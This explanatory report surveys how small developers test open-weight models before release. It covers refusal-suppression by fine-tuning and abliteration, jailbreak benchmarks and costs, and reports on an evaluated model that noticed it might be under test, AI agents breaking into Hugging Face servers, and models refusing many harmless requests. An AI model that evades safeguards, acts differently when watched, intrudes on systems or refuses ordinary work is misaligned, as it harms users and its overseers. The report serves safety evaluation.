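# How Small, Academic and Community Developers Test Open Models Before Release

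## Who releases open models, and why must testing come first?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and their final values determine what the model can do. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Other developers upload them to a public site for sharing models, very often Hugging Face. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It is not necessarily open source, since many developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

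A developer can't control copies of a model once it publishes the weights, so it has to look for serious dangers beforehand. The gravest involve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and offensive cybersecurity. Large laboratories, the well-funded companies that train models at or near the frontier, have their own teams to look for these dangers. Small developers (startups, university groups, public research projects and volunteer groups) also publish weights, but they have far less money or staff for testing.

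### What publication allows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, presents the case for openness largely in terms of access. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but groups without that money can download a finished one, study it, and adapt it to a minority language or a job such as medical note-taking. More outsiders can look for flaws, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find them. Users who run the model on their own machines also don't need to send sensitive data to another company's servers.

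Local control already has practical uses. The Swiss canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents in-house with Apertus, a Swiss academic model, according to CSCS (2026), the national supercomputing centre that helps build it. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, runs the same model in its newsroom, where journalists use a tool based on it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. A local copy also stays the same over time, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice.

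Open models also help researchers and, at least sometimes, defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the frontier. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reported the incident alongside a letter from the same month in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct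 risks" but argued that they also strengthen defence. Days later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, disputed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both positions suit the businesses of those who hold them, and the Hugging Face incident alone does not settle the disagreement.

The risks come from the same freedom. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, filter questions and answers, and close accounts, but a person who has the weights can switch off any filter outside the model, retrain the model and run it unobserved. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

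### Why a later discovery comes too late

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have released a corrected version, but users could have kept running the faulty one.

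A hosting site can take a model's page down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But removing the page does not affect copies that people have stored or uploaded elsewhere, which are an ordinary part of open release. For example, the Hugging Face page *Inkling - Independent Apache 2.0 Mirror* offers a copy of a model that the American startup Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The page's owner has no connection with the company, but the licence permits the copy, and it would remain available if the company deleted its own upload.

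Hardware requirements slow the spread somewhat. The full version of Inkling needs at least two terabytes of memory across a cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), and a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the GPUs needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more. But renting GPUs costs less up front, and developers also make small models that imitate larger ones and run on a personal computer. Expensive hardware limits who can use a dangerous model for now, but the developer still cannot recall the model after releasing it.

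The release candidate, the finished version that a developer tests to decide whether to publish, is therefore the last version for which test results can still affect the release. If the tests find problems, the developer can withhold the model, retrain it, or give access to progressively larger groups while watching for trouble. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 over fears of misuse, as Axios recalled in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Bengio and colleagues otherwise avoid recommending policies in their report, but they say that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, and that these models need extra tests beyond those for closed models because bad actors can remove the protections.

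### Who the developers are, and what "small" means

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build Apertus with CSCS as a public project, and they publish the training data and code along with the weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has up to 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using up to 4,096 GPUs. Version 1.5, which also handles images and audio, followed on 24 July 2026. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people have downloaded it more than four million times in a year, but that weaknesses on key tasks hold it back.

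The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, makes the OLMo models and publishes their data and code. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. It now has a nonprofit with paid staff but still relies on volunteers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list both among the few organisations whose models outsiders can reproduce. They say open language models began to flourish with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that came out of the EleutherAI community in 2021.

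Thinking Machines Lab is a well-financed startup that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Its model Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at any one time. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed" and is meant to give customers a good base to adapt.

People call all four small, by which they mean at least three things: few staff, little revenue, or little training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training). A developer can be small in all three senses, as EleutherAI was at the time of GPT-J, or in only some of them. The Apertus report lists a core team of 17 and some 70 further contributors, nearly all of them at universities and research centres, and the project gives its product away. But training its 70-billion-parameter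 model took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues call it the first fully open model at that scale. A new company can likewise spend its investors' money on a very large model long before it earns much.

A developer can be small in staff, money or compute, and each affects testing differently. Staff numbers determine whether anyone in the organisation has the time and expertise to run tests, and money determines whether it can hire people from outside. Compute is a rough guide to how capable the model is, and so to how much there is to test for. A team of three safety researchers therefore has a harder job at an organisation with a supercomputer than at one with a modest model.

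### The kinds of test

Developers have five main ways to test a release candidate, listed below roughly from least to most expensive. The order is only approximate because doing an earlier test carefully can cost more than doing a later one carelessly.

Public benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored automatically, that anyone can run on any model to compare its performance with that of other models. Some measure knowledge or skill, and others measure refusals. StrongREJECT, for example, consists of harmful requests that a model should decline. FORTRESS pairs such requests with harmless ones that look similar, to catch models that refuse too much. A benchmark does not test for dangers that its designers did not think of.

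Red-teaming means trying to make a model do harm. In automated red-teaming, a program, often a second language model, writes the attacks, checks the replies and tries again. The developer learns whether a long search finds prompts that get past the model's refusals.

The developer makes a refusal-suppressed variant, a copy of the model that no longer declines harmful requests, and runs capability evaluations on it. These measure what a model can do, whether or not it would normally refuse. The results estimate what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards. The accuracy of this estimate depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training, because too little effort makes a model look safer than it is.

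In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or security researchers probe the model. They can judge whether an answer would help an attacker or only sounds useful, and they can follow up on surprising replies, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low, because red teams miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. This warning is especially relevant to small developers. Results also vary with the team's members, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

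In an uplift study, some participants attempt a hazardous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with the model's help, while others attempt it with only a baseline such as the internet. The difference between the groups' results shows how much the model helps. Of the tests on the list, only an uplift study measures this directly, and it needs the most people.

### Why a refusal score says little about an open model

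Training gives a model the ability to answer questions about subjects such as virology, and also a tendency to refuse some of them. A refusal benchmark measures that tendency. This is reasonable for a hosted model, since every user gets the version that the company runs. But a person who has the weights can remove the tendency and leave most of the ability in place. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. He may be exaggerating about obscure models, but a developer would be unwise to assume that nobody will retrain theirs.

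In the Inkling card, Thinking Machines Lab compares six open and three closed models on StrongREJECT, and all nine score between 98.0% and 99.8%. Inkling scores 98.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI, scores 98.5%. Their scores are nearly equal even though anyone can retrain Inkling to stop refusing and only OpenAI controls the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Refusals in an open model still do some good because, as Bengio and colleagues note, many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them. A refusal test therefore gives a fair idea of what casual users will get from the model, but it cannot show what a determined attacker will get. For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk depends much more on whether the model has dangerous abilities than on its refusal score.

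For that reason, Thinking Machines Lab also tested refusal-suppressed variants of Inkling in the CBRN and cyber domains, alongside internal evaluations and external testing. It concluded that the model posed no risk of material uplift beyond what open-weight models already offered. This is a judgement about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. The card gives figures for the refusal benchmarks but not for these more important tests, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues point out that even if such findings are correct, a series of small, individually acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one, because each developer compares its model with those already released.

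## What does testing cost a large laboratory, and what can a small developer afford?

A system card is the document in which a large laboratory describes a new model's tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a closed model, the most capable the company has broadly deployed. It gives figures for computing time, outside testers and experts but no costs, so a comparison with small developers has to start from the amount of work.

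### What large laboratories report

OpenAI used automated red-teaming to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects without being redesigned for each one. One measured portion of this search took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one GPU), counted in A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The figure covers only Astra, the model under attack, and leaves out the models that wrote the attacks, so the whole effort was larger by an unknown amount. The attacking programs could also read Astra's private reasoning and the internal policies behind its safeguards, which made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for an outsider.

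Four private red-teaming firms attacked the safeguards too, through an interface that showed them which layer had blocked a request. Other outside groups tested what Astra could do or how it behaved. The nonprofit SecureBio covered biology, and the security company Irregular ran three sets of hacking tasks, one with 226 challenges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a new test of whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment.

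Even here, some testers had little time. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in models, had three days, and it had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. It still ran a single scenario 30,000 times. But Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it found weak evidence about Astra, partly because the testing period was short. The possibility of a test also came up in Astra's written reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, so the model might behave differently in real use.

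Much of the expert labour goes into making the tests. Experts also have to take them, because a model's score on a biology test means little until the developer knows how well experts do on the same questions. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take one test of laboratory troubleshooting and 12 take another, called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists created TroubleshootingBench by writing out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories and making three questions from each, which independent experts then reviewed. Astra scored 48%, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36%. OpenAI now suspects that the test is becoming too easy for models and may retire it, which would mean writing new questions and recruiting experts again.

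For its newer biology tests, the company obtained unpublished experimental data from a biotechnology firm and academic researchers, and asked 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, mainly to prepare for more dangerous models in future.

The cybersecurity tests show why automated scoring is not always enough. OpenAI's experts watched Astra try to break into a web browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. An organisation without such experts could have misreported the first result.

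Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, lists a virology uplift trial, expert red-teaming, and further red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A company that releases several models a year can also reuse some of its work. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. Large laboratories can also get feedback from business partners. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave OpenAI feedback on real uses of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Their feedback could reveal problems that a developer with few customers would miss, though they were not a safety panel.

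*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay at least $1 billion over five years to the consulting firm Accenture, which will place evaluators inside Anthropic. The figure doesn't show how much of the money is for evaluation, and Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding product, so the sum shouldn't be treated as the price of testing a model. Anthropic wrote that the money for such evaluators should come from pooled or government funds, which do not exist yet.

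A large testing effort also does not guarantee a clear answer. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites Anthropic's admission that, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A small developer with a much weaker model may find it easier to reach a firm conclusion. If the model scores poorly on simple tests of dangerous knowledge, even after a serious effort to elicit that knowledge, there is less left to investigate.

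### How OpenAI tested an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Like a small developer that publishes weights, it could not recall them after release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before it was released, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

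The testers used a method they call malicious fine-tuning, in which they trained the finished model further to improve its performance in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The million dollars is the imagined attacker's budget, and the paper does not give the cost of the study.

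The team first used reinforcement learning to make a refusal-suppressed variant. In this method, a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward, which here went to answers that complied with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the team reports that this kind of training can leave scores on a general science benchmark intact.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. They used public sets of biology and chemistry questions, along with private material that included a dataset made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. They also took laboratory procedures from the internet, had another OpenAI model insert errors, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They chose this exercise because in early experiments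 gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. The researchers acknowledge that assembling some of the material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on high-school and college challenges, among others, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also ran the model in five simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps.

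To interpret their results, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. So if the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that the retrained model was below that level too.

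The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. The retrained version still scored well below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 overall on the internal evaluations in both domains. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how scientists pick up at the bench, but did worse on the other tests. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on one test of laboratory procedures. Its lead on TroubleshootingBench was statistically significant.

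OpenAI also had outside help from SecureBio, and together they ran four more automated biology tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the results support the comparison with o3 better than the claim about open-weight models as a group.

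Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The comparison with other open models was uneven because the team retrained only gpt-oss. An attacker could retrain DeepSeek's model in the same way, so the study may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored as high or nearly as high as the released gpt-oss did without browsing.

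The estimate of the worst case is less certain. It depends on how good OpenAI's training methods were, and a later attacker may have better ones. The researchers tried some alternatives, but taking the most common answer from many attempts did not raise the biology scores, and simpler forms of fine-tuning did little to improve cybersecurity performance. As a precaution during the original training, OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. The researchers found no sign that this had weakened the model, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the reduction.

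A small developer could copy the part of this study that suppressed refusals. The training in biology and cybersecurity is much harder to reproduce because OpenAI used its own reinforcement learning system and private datasets. OpenAI also had a version of o3 without refusals for comparison, which outsiders cannot download. A small developer can still compare its model with other open-weight models, which it can also retrain. That comparison would be fairer than OpenAI's, but each additional model adds to the computing bill.

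OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to members of the public who found new vulnerabilities in the two gpt-oss models. It held the contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and asked entrants to look for faults such as deception, cheating on tasks, deliberate underperformance in tests and misuse of tools (Weedon, 2025). In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, Weedon welcomed the wider participation but wanted to know how the judges would weigh the findings and whether OpenAI would act on them.

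The contest could help with later models, but it came too late to affect the release of these two. The prize money does not include the work of organising the contest and judging the entries, or the unpaid time of participants who won nothing. A less famous developer would probably attract fewer participants.

### What an uplift study takes

OpenAI's study did not measure whether people using the model would succeed in a laboratory. A developer needs an uplift study for that. The largest such study in biology so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), involved 153 novices and ran from June to August 2025.

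The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with language models or with the internet alone. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble viral reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance so that they could not choose a favourable measure after seeing the data. The main measure was how many participants completed the core sequence of tasks.

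Only four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, but even this difference could plausibly be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit.

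The study's 153 participants were too few to show whether language models raise or lower the completion rate. The internet group's rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, but with groups of this size the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with language models lowering the completion rate by nearly nine points or raising it by about six, and a six-point rise would nearly double the internet group's rate.

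To have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a developer would need about 640 people, 320 in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That is four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. An easier task would produce more successes and so need fewer people, but success at it would be weaker evidence that someone could make a weapon.

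Wages alone would be a serious expense for a small group. At an assumed $20 an hour, paying 153 people for one 40-hour week comes to $122,400, before any spending on laboratory space, materials, instructors or safety. A summer-long trial could cost several times as much. Because it takes months, the models tested may be out of date by the time the results appear, as happened here.

### What small developers have to spend

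Ai2, which makes the OLMo models, has published an unusually clear account of its computing costs. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using 1,024 H100 GPUs for about 56 days, at an estimated cost of roughly $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes the salaries of the people who built the models.

OpenAI used 200,000 A100-hours on one portion of its red-teaming search. An H100 does about three times as much arithmetic per hour as an A100, so this corresponds to some 65,000 H100-hours. A small developer would pay about $130,000 to rent that much at Ai2's price, though OpenAI's own costs may have been different. Part of one kind of test would therefore cost the developer almost 5% as much as the computing for Olmo 3.

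Other small developers receive much of their computing power as a grant or gift. Google let EleutherAI train GPT-J on its chips for free through a research programme. The Apertus team uses machines at CSCS, the Swiss supercomputing centre. If the centre's GPUs averaged 40% of an H100's top speed, the 6 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train the largest Apertus model would have taken about four million GPU-hours, worth some $8 million at Ai2's price. A few thousand extra GPU-hours for testing would add only about 0.1% to that.

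A grant of supercomputer time cannot be used to pay specialists such as virologists. A university group may therefore be able to run automated tests for weeks at no charge but have no specialists unless colleagues in other departments volunteer. Staff numbers are just as limiting. The core team of Apertus had 17 people, fewer than the 19 scientists OpenAI asked to take a single biology test.

Startups may have more money, but their published accounts of testing can lack detail. Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling mentions outside red-teamers but does not give the number of people involved in testing, their hours or the cost.

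### A worked budget

Inkling is a useful example because its card specifies the hardware. The full version needs 16 H200 GPUs or eight of the newer B300s. A compressed version runs on eight H200s or four B300s. The budget below is for a hypothetical developer that rents H200s to test the full version of a model the same size. It assumes $4 per GPU-hour, twice Ai2's price for an H100, to allow for a newer chip and a short rental. It also assumes $100 an hour for the developer's own engineers and $200 an hour for outside specialists. These are round numbers, not quotes from suppliers.

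At the first level, the developer runs public benchmarks and automated red-teaming for a week. The model under test runs on 16 GPUs, and the models that write the attacks and score the answers run on another eight. An engineer spends two weeks setting up the tests and checking the results.

The second level adds a refusal-suppressed variant. The developer makes it with a light form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, which takes three days on 32 GPUs. Capability evaluations on the variant then take three more days on 16 GPUs. All of this takes another three weeks of an engineer's time.

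At the third level, ten specialists each spend a week probing the variant. The developer keeps 16 GPUs running for 80 hours so that the specialists can use the variant, and an engineer spends two weeks supporting them.

| Running total | Automated tests | Plus refusal-suppressed variant | Plus outside specialists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPU-hours | 4,032 | 7,488 | 8,768 |
| Compute | $16,100 | $30,000 | $35,100 |
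| Engineers | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| Specialists | $0 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Total | $24,100 | $50,000 | $143,100 |

Compute is the largest expense at the first two levels, but at the third level the specialists cost more than twice as much as all the GPUs. People, including the engineers, account for three-quarters of the total. Specialists would still cost more than compute even if GPUs cost twice as much, or if the specialists charged only $100 an hour.

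Whether specialists' time or compute costs more depends on how hard the developer tries to bring out the model's abilities. Specialists' time is the larger cost in a modest campaign such as the second level, which only removes refusals. A developer that matched the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined would spend at least $1 million on GPU time, enough to pay for 5,000 hours of specialists' work at these rates, and compute would be by far the largest cost. A search on the scale of OpenAI's automated red-teaming would also cost more than the specialists, at about $130,000 for the measured portion alone.

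A smaller model also costs less to run during testing. The 70 billion parameters of Apertus take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, and two H200s can run it. A week of testing would use 336 GPU-hours for the model itself, compared with 2,688 for Inkling, and those hours would cost $1,300 instead of $10,800. The specialists would cost the same, because a virologist needs as long to judge an answer from a small model as from a large one. A developer could also save money on a large model by testing the compressed version, but would need to check that the results hold for the full version, because compression can change a model's answers.

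A startup that has spent millions on training can afford $143,100, which is about 5% of what Ai2 estimated for Olmo 3's compute and less than a third of OpenAI's prize fund. A volunteer group without cash may not be able to, even if someone donates all the GPUs. The budget is enough only if good tests already exist and the developer can find ten suitable specialists when it needs them. A developer that had to write its own biology questions and recruit scientists to establish a baseline, as OpenAI did, would spend more on people.

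## How have universities and volunteer groups reviewed their own models?

The groups behind Stanford's Alpaca (2023), the volunteer-built BLOOM (2022) and the Swiss Apertus models (2025 and 2026) each had to decide for themselves what to check before release. Alpaca and BLOOM are mainly of historical interest because they came out before most of today's tests for dangerous abilities existed. Apertus 1.5 is a recent example with an unusually full public account of its checks.

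### Alpaca

Five PhD students and three faculty members at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built Alpaca for less than $600, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The price was low because they started with an existing model, a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA that Meta had shared with researchers under a non-commercial licence. They trained it on 52,000 instructions and answers that they had generated with an OpenAI model, and found that it performed much like OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

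Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) limited the Alpaca model to academic use for three reasons. LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to build competing models, and the team wrote that "we have not designed adequate safety measures". Even so, the team published the training data, the procedure for generating it and the training recipe. They withheld the weights until LLaMA's creators gave permission, and put a demo online in the meantime.

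The demo partly replaced a safety test. Stanford CRFM asked users to report any worrying behaviour so the team could understand and reduce it. But The Stanford Daily reported that the team closed the demo less than a week after launch. Stanford cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

Closing the demo was easy because it ran on Stanford's computers, but it did little to limit the model's spread. The code stayed public, someone had leaked LLaMA's weights earlier that month, and outsiders soon used the method to train their own versions. The team later published the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so anyone who had LLaMA could rebuild Alpaca.

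The eight researchers assessed the risks themselves. Meta could have used its rights over LLaMA to refuse permission to publish the weights, but nobody had asked it to judge whether Alpaca was safe. The lack of an outside safety review probably mattered little for a model this weak. But the same recipe applied to a much stronger base model would give a small team a much more capable system, again for very little money.

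### BLOOM

BigScience was a year-long collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers. Hugging Face coordinated it, and French public bodies gave it time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

BLOOM's volunteers put much of their effort into how they built the model. Early on, they agreed on an ethical charter of shared values such as openness and inclusivity. Working groups chose data sources language by language and discussed who should control the data. The volunteers also wrote a Responsible AI License, which let anyone download BLOOM if they agreed not to use it for certain purposes, such as exploiting children or giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on a modified version had to impose the same restrictions. Other developers, including the makers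 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, soon adopted similar licences.

This kind of licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company that openly breaks the terms. It has little effect on someone who downloads the model and misuses it in private, because the developer will probably never find out.

BigScience's published tests of BLOOM included one for social stereotypes in English and French, two of the model's 46 languages. None of the tests measured whether BLOOM could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Leaving this out was normal in 2022. WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge that the Apertus team uses, did not appear until 2024.

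### Apertus 1.0

When Apertus 1.0 came out in September 2025, its developers assumed that users could train away its refusals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore preferred to keep harmful material out of the training data. They filtered out toxic text and personal information, and honored website owners' opt-outs. None of the filters they list removed knowledge of weapons, as those in EleutherAI's Deep Ignorance project did. The team left jailbreak resistance to whoever runs the model as a service.

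The benchmark results reflected this choice. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, either made directly or wrapped in human-written jailbreaks. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with 10.3% of the direct requests and 36.2% of the jailbroken ones.

The researchers also tested the Apertus models by hand, using a jailbroken version for the weapons tests. They first asked it for instructions for making chemical and other indiscriminate weapons at home. It returned fragments that would look credible to the general public, including some worrying ingredients, but nothing more useful than what a person could quickly find elsewhere. They then gave it procedures that experts recognise as dangerous and asked what would happen. It gave only general warnings about the reactions and did not identify that a procedure could produce a weapon in any of the languages they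 tried.

This second test suits a group with little money. An untrained person can find plenty of recipes online but can't tell which ones work, so a model that could pick out the good ones would be a real help. The test requires someone who already knows the answers, but not a laboratory.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues found nothing that they thought should delay the release of the Apertus models. They noticed that the models were more likely to confirm false medical claims in languages with less training data, but accepted this because Apertus did much better in this area than other open-weight models.

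After the release, users reported that the models' answers broke down in long conversations, especially when the user switched languages. The benchmarks had not measured this fault. In response, the team added an automatic check for repetitive text to its tests for the next version.

### How the Apertus 1.5 review worked

For the next version, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal review. The project tested every release candidate by hand. Its safety and security lead then made a recommendation, which informed the release decision along with the full results. A single risk that was both likely and severe could block the model. The description of the review does not identify who made the final decision, so it is unclear whether the project could have overruled its safety lead.

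The testers examined each candidate in two forms. They talked to the ordinary version over several turns and several conversations, playing a malicious user who pretends to have an innocent interest. They also made a variant with its refusals suppressed, which practitioners call an "abliterated" model. To do this without further training, they compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, found the pattern that goes with refusing, and edited the weights so that the model could no longer produce it.

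Almost any developer with a GPU can use this method. But it only removes refusals, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking. The Apertus tests therefore show what someone could get from the model with little effort, and a well-funded attacker could get more.

The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They included Serbian because it has less training data and a different alphabet, and because many people in Switzerland speak it.

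Three outside organisations had early access to the models, including the refusal-suppressed variants. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested the models' hacking abilities. The Cyber-Defence Campus of armasuisse, the Swiss defence department's procurement and technology office, looked at their overall risk. Spiez Laboratory, the federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had access to evaluate their knowledge of weapons. The last two are independent of the Apertus team but less so of the state behind the project, because they belong to the federal government, which also funds ETH Zurich and EPFL.

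Apertus thus reached the third level of the budget in the previous section, the one with outside specialists. Xu and colleagues do not report how many testers took part, how many hours they spent or what the project paid them. The review still shows that an academic project can get specialist help if the right public bodies are willing. A volunteer group without a national government's support would find this harder.

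### What the benchmarks showed

Xu and colleagues compared the new models with their predecessors and three models from other developers. All the figures below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench, successful attacks (lower is better) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 | 21.0 | 1.6 | 39.2 |
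| WMDP, correct answers on hazardous subjects | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 57.1 |
| BBQ, avoiding social bias (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 75.3 | 72.0 |
| ToxiGen, recognising toxic text (higher is better) | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 87.3 |
| PolyGloToxicityPrompts, toxic output in several languages (lower is better) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.3 |

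The smaller model improved most clearly on direct harmful requests, complying with 16.2% of them in version 1.0 and 1.3% in version 1.5. Jailbreaks still worked 31.5% of the time, down from 39.0%. Because jailbreaks make up most of HarmBench, the overall score fell less sharply. Xu and colleagues accept this result because they expect the models' limited abilities to do more than their refusals to prevent serious misuse.

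Safety training also made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On a set of difficult prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose over the later stages of training from 3.6% to 81.5% for the smaller model and from 2.9% to 67.6% for the larger one. These figures overstate the problem because some of the prompts deserve a refusal, but the team also found the models too cautious when testing them by hand. This is a bad tradeoff for an open model because the extra refusals mainly affect ordinary users.

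The gains on BBQ and ToxiGen call for some caution because the team consulted both tests while adjusting the models. On the two measures of toxic output, which the team did not use while adjusting the models, the new models did slightly worse than the old ones. In the multilingual test, the larger model's toxic output rose from 3.7% to 7.0%, which is still low but suggests that the gains did not carry over to every other test.

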